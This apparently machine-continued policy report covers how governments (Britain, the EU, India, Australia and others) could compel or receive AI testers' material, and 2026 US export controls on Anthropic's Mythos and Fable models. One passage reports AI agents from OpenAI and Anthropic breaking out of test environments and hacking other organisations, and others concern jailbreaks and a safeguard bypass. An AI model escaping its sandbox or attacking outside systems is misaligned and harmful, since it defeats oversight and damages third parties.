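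Ministers can also now require companies to report planned changes to their systems in advance. The section creating this power does not require a judge's approval, but it applies only to companies that have already assisted with a warrant, authorisation or notice. Technical capability and national security notices now lapse after two years unless a minister renews them or adds new requirements, and a commissioner must approve either step.

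### The notice to Apple

Apple's dispute with the British government is the best documented case of these powers being used on a foreign technology company. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud, its online storage service, on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the files even when it receives a lawful order. The Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice directed at this protection, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users. Martin (2026) describes the withdrawal as apparent compliance in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

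By then or soon afterwards, Apple had brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to hide Apple's name or the subject of the claim. Campaigners brought their own claim, which Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* explains.

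American officials objected to the British demand. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recount both statements in their judgment of 19 November 2026. They add that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of "a change of circumstances" and that Apple brought a second in July 2026.

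The November judgment confirmed publicly that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges inferred that the government had authorised press briefings, and it had also allowed Apple to brief American officials (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). They concluded that the government had not shown how confirmation would damage national security. The tribunal has not yet ruled whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. The full terms remain secret, though the government maintains that the notice only requires Apple to preserve its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

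The secrecy is the part of Apple's case most relevant to a developer considering a British tester. Apple needed British permission to discuss the notice with the US government. In a letter to the tribunal, two members of Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to give Congress more detail. An evaluator under a similar notice could not warn a developer without permission. Press leaks and political attention brought Apple's notice into the open, and a small evaluator would be less likely to attract them.

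The case is weaker evidence that Britain would use the Act to take a developer's secrets. The press reports describe a demand for continued access to customers' accounts, and an evaluator has few or no customers. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". The secrecy supports that comparison, but the procedure does not, because a British judge has to approve a notice and Apple has twice challenged the government before a tribunal, which ruled against the government on secrecy.

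### Where AISI sits in government

AISI's website is out of date about which department AISI belongs to. The page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 30 November, still places AISI in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But in July the government announced that the Cabinet Office would take over responsibility for AISI, and that other departments would take over the science department's functions (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). By October the Cabinet Office was answering to Parliament for AISI's work.

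The move matters because a directorate is not normally a legal entity separate from its department. Agreements that AISI made before July were probably with the old science department, whose contracts would normally pass to its successor. A developer should get written confirmation that the confidentiality terms still apply, and should check whether "the recipient" means AISI's staff or the whole Cabinet Office. Under the wider definition, an official who has never worked on testing could read the material without this counting as disclosure to an outside party.

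AISI is also now closer to the Prime Minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Her advisory work included national security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She has since become AISI's vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Someone with two such roles may learn a developer's test results in one and need them in the other, so a contract that limits use to testing would be hard to apply to what that person remembers.

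None of this makes AISI an intelligence agency. Its staff are mostly technical specialists who test models.

### Section 19 and the intelligence agencies

Section 19 of the 2008 Act lets a person disclose information to the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) or GCHQ for the purposes of that service's functions. Lawyers call such a provision a gateway. A disclosure made through it does not breach any duty of confidence the person owes, or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed".

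If AISI promised a Californian developer that it would not share a jailbreak with anyone, it could refuse a later request from GCHQ, because section 19 permits disclosure but does not require it. If AISI shared the jailbreak with GCHQ, the developer would have no claim for breach of confidence under British law. No judge or minister would have to approve the disclosure, and nothing in sections 19 to 21 requires anyone to tell the developer.

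The threshold can be low in practice. Under HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, the tax authority's staff can give an agency the information it requests after "a basic explanation" of why the agency needs it. AISI may have stricter rules, but the section does not require them.

Under section 20, a disclosure must not break data protection law or be one that the main parts of the Investigatory Powers Act prohibit. The data protection limit rarely helps a developer, since most test material is not personal data. The other limit prevents people from using section 19 to avoid, for example, the rules on intercepted messages.

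The agencies' own statutes, the Security Service Act 1989 and the Intelligence Services Act 1994, add a further restriction. The head of each agency must ensure that it obtains and discloses information only as far as necessary for its proper functions or for certain other listed purposes. Those functions are broad. GCHQ both collects foreign signals and advises on protecting computer systems, and either task could justify an interest in a model that breaks into networks, but it would be harder to justify passing a developer's training method to a British competitor.

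Section 19 also lets an agency use what it receives for one function in any of its other functions. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. If AISI gives the centre details of a hacking technique so that the centre can warn hospitals, the section lets GCHQ use those details in its intelligence operations. GCHQ may also pass them on where its functions require, possibly to an allied agency. A developer that accepts sharing for defensive purposes therefore needs a written limit on other uses, and even then it would still be relying on the government's good faith.

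### Freedom of information requests

As part of a government department, AISI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, under which anyone can ask for its records. Several exemptions make it unlikely that a competitor or a journalist could get test results on a developer's model this way. One protects information that a public body obtained from someone else in confidence, and others protect trade secrets, commercial interests and national security.

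The confidentiality exemption is strong because officials do not have to apply the Act's general public interest test, although a public interest defence can still matter in deciding whether release would breach confidence. But the exemption covers only information that AISI obtained from someone else, so it clearly fits a developer's description of its safeguards and less clearly fits scores from AISI's own tests. For those scores, AISI might have to rely on the commercial or national security exemptions, which usually require officials to consider whether the public interest favours release.

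A separate exemption covers information that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them. Officials can refuse to confirm whether they hold any such information. If AISI gave GCHQ a jailbreak for a developer's model, the developer would be unlikely to find out through a freedom of information request.

### What AISI has said about sharing

AISI has received models and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind shares "proprietary models, data and ideas" with it under a research partnership (Google DeepMind, 2025). This access does not imply that AISI gives the material to intelligence agencies, but it increases what AISI could give them.

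AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working together to help plan the government's response when AI agents cause serious harm. The response would be slower if AISI could not tell the centre what it had learned about the model involved. A developer that wants Britain to handle such an incident well has some reason to let AISI share this information, at least in an emergency.

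AISI may also share information abroad. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement under which AISI and Australia's new AI Safety Institute aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks. That could mean general lessons about testing rather than one company's secrets, but the overview is worded too broadly to tell whether a particular test result would be covered.

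AISI's account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI also leaves the following unclear:

- whether AISI has promised to keep any material, such as working jailbreaks or access keys, from the intelligence agencies
- whether it would tell a developer before or after sharing something with them
- whether staff on loan from an agency can see developers' material
- whether AISI has ever passed a developer's confidential material to an agency under section 19.

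A developer can settle some of these points in its own agreement, and may already have done so privately. Anyone judging a refusal from outside must rely on public evidence, which shows that AISI could lawfully share a developer's secrets with GCHQ and that the two have regular contact. It does not show that AISI has shared any secrets or broken a promise to a developer.

### A private evaluator in Britain

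Section 19 also applies to private evaluators. According to the official notes to the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008*, "any person" may give information to the agencies despite a duty to keep it confidential. An evaluator in London could therefore voluntarily give them a jailbreak, and the developer would have the same difficulty suing the evaluator in a British court.

The evaluator has more reason than AISI to refuse. It has no duty to advise ministers, it depends on developers' trust for future work, and its directors answer to a board or to shareholders. Unlike China's Article 7, section 19 leaves the evaluator free to decline. If it declines, officials have to use a compulsory power, which under the 2016 Act generally requires approval from both a minister and a judge.

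The police also have powers that apply whether or not the evaluator is a telecommunications operator. When investigating a serious crime, they can ask a judge to order the evaluator to produce confidential business records, though the evaluator can normally tell the developer about the order. Officials who have lawfully obtained encrypted files can also use the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to make whoever holds the key decrypt them. They usually need permission from a judge or a minister, and in some cases they can forbid the key holder to mention the demand. An evaluator in London that holds its own keys is therefore less protected than it may expect.

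The wording of a confidentiality agreement can make some difference. OpenAI's published contract terms allow a tester to disclose what the law requires, so they would not allow an evaluator to make a voluntary disclosure under section 19. A British court would apply section 19 and probably find no breach. A Californian court hearing a claim under Californian law might not accept the British statute as a defence, although the developer could have trouble collecting damages from an evaluator whose money is in Britain.

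These laws give an American developer little reason to refuse an independent British evaluator that has good security and holds only short-lived material. A developer that objects to AISI has a different concern, which is that AISI is free to talk to GCHQ and would remain so if the Investigatory Powers Act were repealed. If the developer cannot accept that contact, it could give AISI a version of the model with its safeguards on and withhold the details of how they work. AISI would then learn less about what the model can do once someone gets past the safeguards.

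## The European Union and other governments that ask to test

The European Commission can demand access to a developer's model, whereas AISI can only ask for it. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks). The Act applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. An American company that sells in Europe may have no right to refuse the Commission access, even if it objects to European surveillance laws.

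### The power to evaluate a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also investigate a model that may pose risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, so national governments may learn of an evaluation in advance. The request for access must include its legal basis, reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

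Detailed rules followed in July 2026 with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can extend to source code, model weights and the machines that host the model, and can match everything the developer's own employees can reach. Voluntary testers almost never get that much access. The Commission could examine the weights on the developer's own machines, so it would not necessarily need a copy.

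The same rules let the Commission make a developer switch off any logging of the Commission's use of the model, where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But with logging off, the developer might not notice that an intruder had stolen the AI Office's key.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with annual sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access, but the current text of Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for every breach it lists. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may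 cancel, reduce or increase it.

The power is much weaker before a model's release, when outside testing is most useful. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market. It also exempts models made and used solely for scientific research, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some duties still begin before release, such as notifying the Commission once a developer knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

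If the AI Office asks for a model a month before launch, the developer can probably decline. Declining is risky because the AI Office may be able to demand access once the model is on sale. In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a release if it sees a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. A developer can avoid all this by keeping the model out of Europe. The EU waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

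### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, monitoring of how people use models, and external evaluation (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A developer that turns away outside testers may therefore have to explain its testing arrangements to the AI Office.

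The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions because their AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

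There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model. It prefers to start with informal talks with developers, and it has few staff to do more than that. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The summer's incidents may also be a poor basis for a first case, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers agents that escape during pre-release testing.

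### Whether a member state can reach the AI Office's files

*Article 78* of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. But the Commission and member states may still exchange information and warnings, and any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law still applies. The Commission may also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

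A treaty protocol protects the AI Office's files more firmly. It makes the EU's archives "inviolable" and exempts EU premises from search and confiscation. In July 2016, Slovenian police investigating officials of the country's central bank seized documents and computers from the bank, including material connected with the European Central Bank. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that Slovenia had broken the protocol. The police needed either the European Central Bank's agreement or the Court's permission, even though the documents were in a national building and the police were investigating crimes under national law.

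An intelligence service has no more power here than the police. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, and the AI Act does not affect that responsibility. But the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Belgian security service therefore cannot lawfully order the AI Office in Brussels to hand over a jailbreak. The EU itself has no intelligence agency that can compel disclosure.

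The Commission can still choose to share information, and sometimes it is required to. In 1990 the Court of Justice ordered it to give inspection reports to a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing industry, unless it could show that disclosure would harm the functioning of the European Communities, the EU's predecessor. A national court investigating a cyberattack could make a similar request for test records. The Commission could object, and the Court of Justice would settle any dispute.

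The protocol also does not prevent spying. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2013 described how GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company that served the EU institutions, while Britain was a member state. The protocol does not bind the United States either. The Commission has long used Microsoft's office software, so the CLOUD Act could also apply. A developer should therefore ask where the Commission will store the test material and who will hold the encryption keys.

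### National institutes and hired experts

This objection is stronger against a member state's own institute than against the AI Office. France's INESIA, for example, brings together several public bodies to evaluate AI, and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps to run it. If INESIA tested a model for the French government, its files would not be EU archives. French officials could share them within the government under French law, much as AISI can share information with GCHQ. But the developer would normally be free to refuse INESIA's request.

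The Commission may also hire independent experts to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list or the scientific panel, or through a public contract. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the two have had any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security before the appointment, and the expert must promise confidentiality.

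That promise does not protect an expert in Paris from a French court order. It is uncertain whether the protocol covers the expert's files. The Slovenian documents counted as EU archives partly because national central banks and the European Central Bank belong to one system, whereas a contractor has a looser connection to the Commission. If police arrived with a warrant, the expert could ask the Commission to intervene, but neither would know to object to a secret interception.

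A developer can comment on the Commission's choice of expert but cannot veto it. The grounds for comment are the expert's competence, independence from AI companies and ability to do the work carefully and objectively. The rules do not mention the surveillance laws of the expert's country. A developer worried about those laws would do better to argue that the expert cannot keep the material secure, since the Commission may end an appointment for inadequate confidentiality measures.

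It could also ask that the expert work on the Commission's machines or its own, so that no transcripts reach the expert's office. The AI Office has been looking for advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. Testers who worked inside a developer's systems would take away much less that a government could demand.

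### Police demands under the e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one EU country to order an online service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case. Previously they usually had to ask the other country's authorities to obtain it. The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark. It covers communications services, internet domain services and companies for which storing customers' data is a defining part of the service, provided they operate in the EU. As with the CLOUD Act, orders can cover data wherever it is stored.

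A private evaluator is usually a customer of such companies, so the order would go to its cloud or email host. Suppose German investigators think that criminals used a jailbreak from an evaluator in Paris, which keeps its notes with an Irish cloud provider. They would proceed as follows:

1. A German judge approves an order for the notes. A prosecutor could approve one for basic account details, but not for the content of files. The suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though some cybercrimes qualify regardless.
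2. The order should normally go to the evaluator if the evaluator is itself a covered service provider. Otherwise, or if approaching it could harm the investigation, the order goes to the host.
3. In most cases that involve content, the German authorities also notify Ireland, which has ten days to object on limited grounds, such as a threat to fundamental rights.
4. The host must produce the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Member states must provide for fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for providers that refuse.

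The host can be barred from telling its customer, the evaluator, about the order, so the evaluator might not be able to warn the developer in time. If the host believes the order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, it can object, and a German court then weighs the interests on both sides. OVHcloud asked for a similar weighing in Canada, but the regulation gives hosts a defined procedure for it.

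The regulation is for criminal investigations, so an intelligence service cannot use it merely to find out what a model can do. It also gives public testers some protection, because if a host stores data for a public authority, only that authority's own country can use one of these orders to get it. German prosecutors, for example, could not use an order to take INESIA's files from its cloud provider.

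### Seven other governments

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada and India all have public institutes that test AI models or want to. Most of these institutes depend on developers' goodwill. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, goes a little further by requiring developers of the largest models to report how they assess and reduce risks. Israel matters because of its private evaluators. Irregular, a security company with Israeli roots formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

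Police in all seven countries can obtain a tester's records in a criminal investigation. For each country, the table applies the five questions to the power that seems most relevant to a tester.

| Country and law | Whom it binds | What it can demand | Who approves it | Can the tester refuse, or tell the developer? | Data held abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Code of Criminal Procedure | Anyone with relevant records | Stored records for a criminal case | A judge | It can appeal; a 2025 reform allows secrecy orders | Probably, if the tester can open it from Japan |
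| South Korea: National Intelligence Service Act | State bodies and other relevant organisations | Facts, documents and other help | The head of the intelligence service | It can refuse for a justifiable reason; the article imposes no secrecy | The text does not say |
| Singapore: Criminal Procedure Code | Anyone | Documents, and access to computers | A police officer | No general right to refuse; secrecy depends on other laws | Yes, for computers linked to a serious offence |
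| Australia: Telecommunications Act, as amended in 2018 | Communications providers, very broadly defined | Technical help | The head of a security or police agency, or ministers for new capabilities | No, with fines for refusal and prison for disclosure | Yes, with a defence if foreign law forbids it |
| Canada: Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act | Any person or organisation | Records for a security investigation | A Federal Court judge | It can ask the court to change the order; a judge can require secrecy | Probably, if the tester controls it |
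| India: Information Technology Act, section 69 | Anyone in charge of a computer | Stored data, decryption and access to computers | A senior home ministry official | No, with up to seven years in prison; secrecy applies | Probably, if someone in India can open it |
| Israel: security service and communications laws | Licensed telecommunications companies | Communications records and technical help | The prime minister or the head of the service | The company cannot normally disclose it | Unclear |

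The entries for Canada and Japan could soon be out of date. Since 2025, Canada's government has introduced lawful access legislation that would require electronic service providers to maintain the means to assist the police and the intelligence service. Japan's government has been planning new laws against espionage. A developer that relies on either entry should check which laws are in force on the date of the test.

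### Australia's power to demand help

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies ask a company for technical help, order it to give help it can already provide, or, with the approval of two ministers, order it to build a new capability. The Act covers, among others, companies that write software for use with an online service that has Australian users. An evaluator whose test software connects to a chatbot could be covered.

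The listed kinds of help include assisting access to an electronic service, so on a literal reading the security agency ASIO could order an Australian evaluator to help it use a model without safeguards. The order would have to relate to national security or a serious crime, but it would not need a judge's approval. ASIO would still need a warrant for anything that already requires one, such as reading messages that the law protects. Nobody appears to have tested in public whether querying a foreign developer's model would also need a warrant.

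The law forbids agencies from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or other protections. That limit was important in the debate about phones and messaging apps, but it does little to protect an AI developer, because an evaluator with an access key can open the model without weakening its protections. A company that reveals an order without permission commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

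Voluntary requests may matter more than orders. Published figures from the law's early years show that police agencies relied almost entirely on requests, though the figures exclude ASIO. A company that agrees to a request is immune from civil claims for what it does in response. An Australian evaluator could therefore agree to give ASIO a jailbreak, and the developer would struggle to sue the evaluator in Australia. Section 19 of Britain's Counter-Terrorism Act has a similar effect.

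### India and South Korea

India's section 69 is the closest of these laws to China's. It binds any person in charge of a computer, not only communications companies. An agency can use it to get stored information or to access a computer that generates or receives information. The second power comes close to describing a tester's live connection to a model. A senior civil servant approves the order and a committee of other senior officials reviews it afterwards, with no judge involved.

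The section lists its purposes more specifically than China's National Intelligence Law does. The purposes include India's defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries and the investigation of any offence. An Indian evaluator that tested a model's hacking abilities would hold material relevant to several of these. If it refused an order, the person responsible could go to prison for up to seven years.

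South Korea's law is less severe but easy to overlook. One article lets the director of the National Intelligence Service ask state bodies and "other relevant" organisations for documents and assistance, and they must comply unless they have a justifiable reason not to. South Korea's AI safety institute is almost certainly covered because it belongs to a government-funded research institute, and private evaluators may be too. A promise of confidentiality to a developer might count as a justifiable reason, but the article does not define the term. It also sets no penalty for refusing, so an evaluator could resist a request more easily than under India's law.

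### Reservists in Israel

Israeli law gives the security services special powers over telecommunications companies, but an evaluator would not normally hold a telecommunications licence. The greater risk may come from the evaluator's staff. Many Israelis who work in computer security served in military intelligence, and the army can call them back for reserve duty. An engineer might learn at work how to get past a model's safeguards, then spend a month in a unit that could use that knowledge.

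The engineer would still owe the evaluator confidentiality, and an employee's service record is not evidence of a leak. A developer can deal with this risk without refusing the evaluator. It could ask that people with current intelligence duties not work on the test, or it could let them see the results but not any jailbreaks that work. The same request would make sense for reservists in other countries and for officials on loan to a government institute.

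### Shared powers and different safeguards

Every country in the table lets police obtain stored records from a private organisation, as do the United States, Britain, China and the EU's members. A developer that refused any tester whose government could demand the tester's transcripts would have to refuse testers from all these countries, including evaluators in its own. Secret interception through communications companies is nearly as common, and several states give foreigners less protection from it than they give their own citizens. Canada's signals intelligence agency, for instance, may not direct its activities at Canadians or people in Canada, but it may target a French engineer who writes to a Canadian tester.

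The approval process varies much more. A judge must approve the Canadian and Japanese demands in the table, and EU orders for the content of files. In India, Singapore and South Korea, an official can act alone. The head of an Australian agency can also act alone when ordering a provider to give help it is already able to give.

The laws also differ in whether they cover only a tester's records or may extend to the model itself. Orders for documents, such as Canada's, expose what the tester has already written down, so a developer can limit the risk by having the tester keep few records. India's and Australia's laws, which both impose secrecy, could arguably make a tester help officials use the model. The developer has to control the access key to limit that risk, for example by allowing connections only from its own premises or ending them each evening.

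Going by the wording of the laws alone, an evaluator in Bangalore is in much the same position as one in Beijing, because an official can secretly order either to help. The main legal difference is that Indian courts hear challenges to surveillance orders afterwards, and India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. A developer that rejects the Beijing evaluator and accepts the Bangalore one can defend that choice by citing India's courts or relations between the governments concerned, but not by citing the breadth of China's Article 7.

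## When the developer's own government must agree

A developer may have to refuse a foreign tester because the developer's own government objects, even if the tester's security and the laws that bind the tester are satisfactory. On 13 June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not lawfully have let AISI or any other foreign tester use its two newest models without a US licence, however well British law protected the results. It makes sense to check for such an objection before studying the tester's law, because if there is a ban at home, the developer must refuse regardless of that law.

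The developer's home government may legally order it to refuse access, or may only ask it to. Under an order, the developer must refuse unless it can get a licence. After a request, it can still grant access, though it may face consequences later. A tester refused on these grounds should ask whether there is an order, which model it covers and when it will end.

### How export controls reach a tester

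The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls cover software and technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules count organisations incorporated outside the United States as foreign, along with individuals who are neither citizens nor lawful residents. A British researcher working for METR in the United States on a temporary visa would therefore probably count as foreign, as AISI does.

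Whether a tester needs a licence depends partly on what it receives. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit the export-control rules best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration added weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Outside testers rarely receive weights, so a control limited to weights would hardly affect testing.

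API access is much harder to classify as an export, because the tester never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June.

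The government could reply that distillation, which Anthropic itself fears, lets users copy part of the technology. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

A better argument for the government is that some of the model's answers may be controlled technology. The definition includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thinks it arguably covers what a model writes. This should worry a cyber tester more than an ordinary user, because the tester deliberately tries to get working attacks out of the model. The exemption for software that is already widely available cannot help anyone who wants access before release.

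BIS can restrict a particular company without a general rule by sending it an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. These letters are confidential, so a foreign tester may not know that one exists. But Anthropic announced its letter on the day it arrived, so a developer that receives one can at least sometimes tell a tester why it is refusing access.

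### What the June executive order asks of developers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can:

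- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The order does not mention foreign testers. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the framework could give the US government 30 days with the model before AISI gets access. But the order describes the partners as a means of securing critical infrastructure, which is not really AISI's job for the United States. If AISI is not a trusted partner, the order does not set a start date for its testing.

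Those 30 days could use up most of the time available for testing. If a developer finished a model 35 days before launch and the government took the full 30, AISI would have five days to test it. AISI would have all 35 days if it and the government tested at the same time.

The order states that it creates no power to require a licence before release. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". OpenAI's experience supports this view. On 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it gave officials the list of partners. OpenAI complied even though, according to RANE (2026),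 it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

### Orders and requests in 2026

The US government's involvement in foreign access changed form several times during the year.

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic is about to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to its Mythos programme, according to press reports | Company decision |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign person to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Binding order |
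| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None, though Anthropic keeps coordinating foreign access to Mythos 5 with the government |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first | No known order |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | Company decision |
| 24 September | Politico reports a White House request that American tests come before AISI's | Request |
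| 11–12 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed course, and a British minister says AISI will keep its access | Request dropped |

### The EU's search for access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company offered only a preview, to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI was an early tester. In its trials, Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

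European officials wanted access too, and some planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a final decision on EU access would probably require approval, presumably from the US government. No published American rule required such approval at the time. Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let ENISA into Glasswing.

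The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks who wanted a framework that guaranteed "secure access". Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report of concern about how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. Part of the delay that followed may therefore have been unrelated to the US government.

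### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might also have to block foreign staff who reached the models through internal tools. An American evaluator would have faced the same problem with its foreign researchers.

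Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* that another company claimed to have found a way past the safeguards. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems.

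In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and said the flaws revealed by the bypass were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested the evidence itself and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model it tried could do the same. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, however, argued that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

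Whichever side was right about the bypass, the order was far broader than its stated reason. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for this. A British safety tester was subject to the same ban as a Russian intelligence unit, and Lutnick's reported reasons do not explain how a model might pass from the tester to the unit.

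The Commerce Department narrowed the ban on 26 June, exempting a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter granting the exemption. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 but a French institute could not.

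Four days later the department lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

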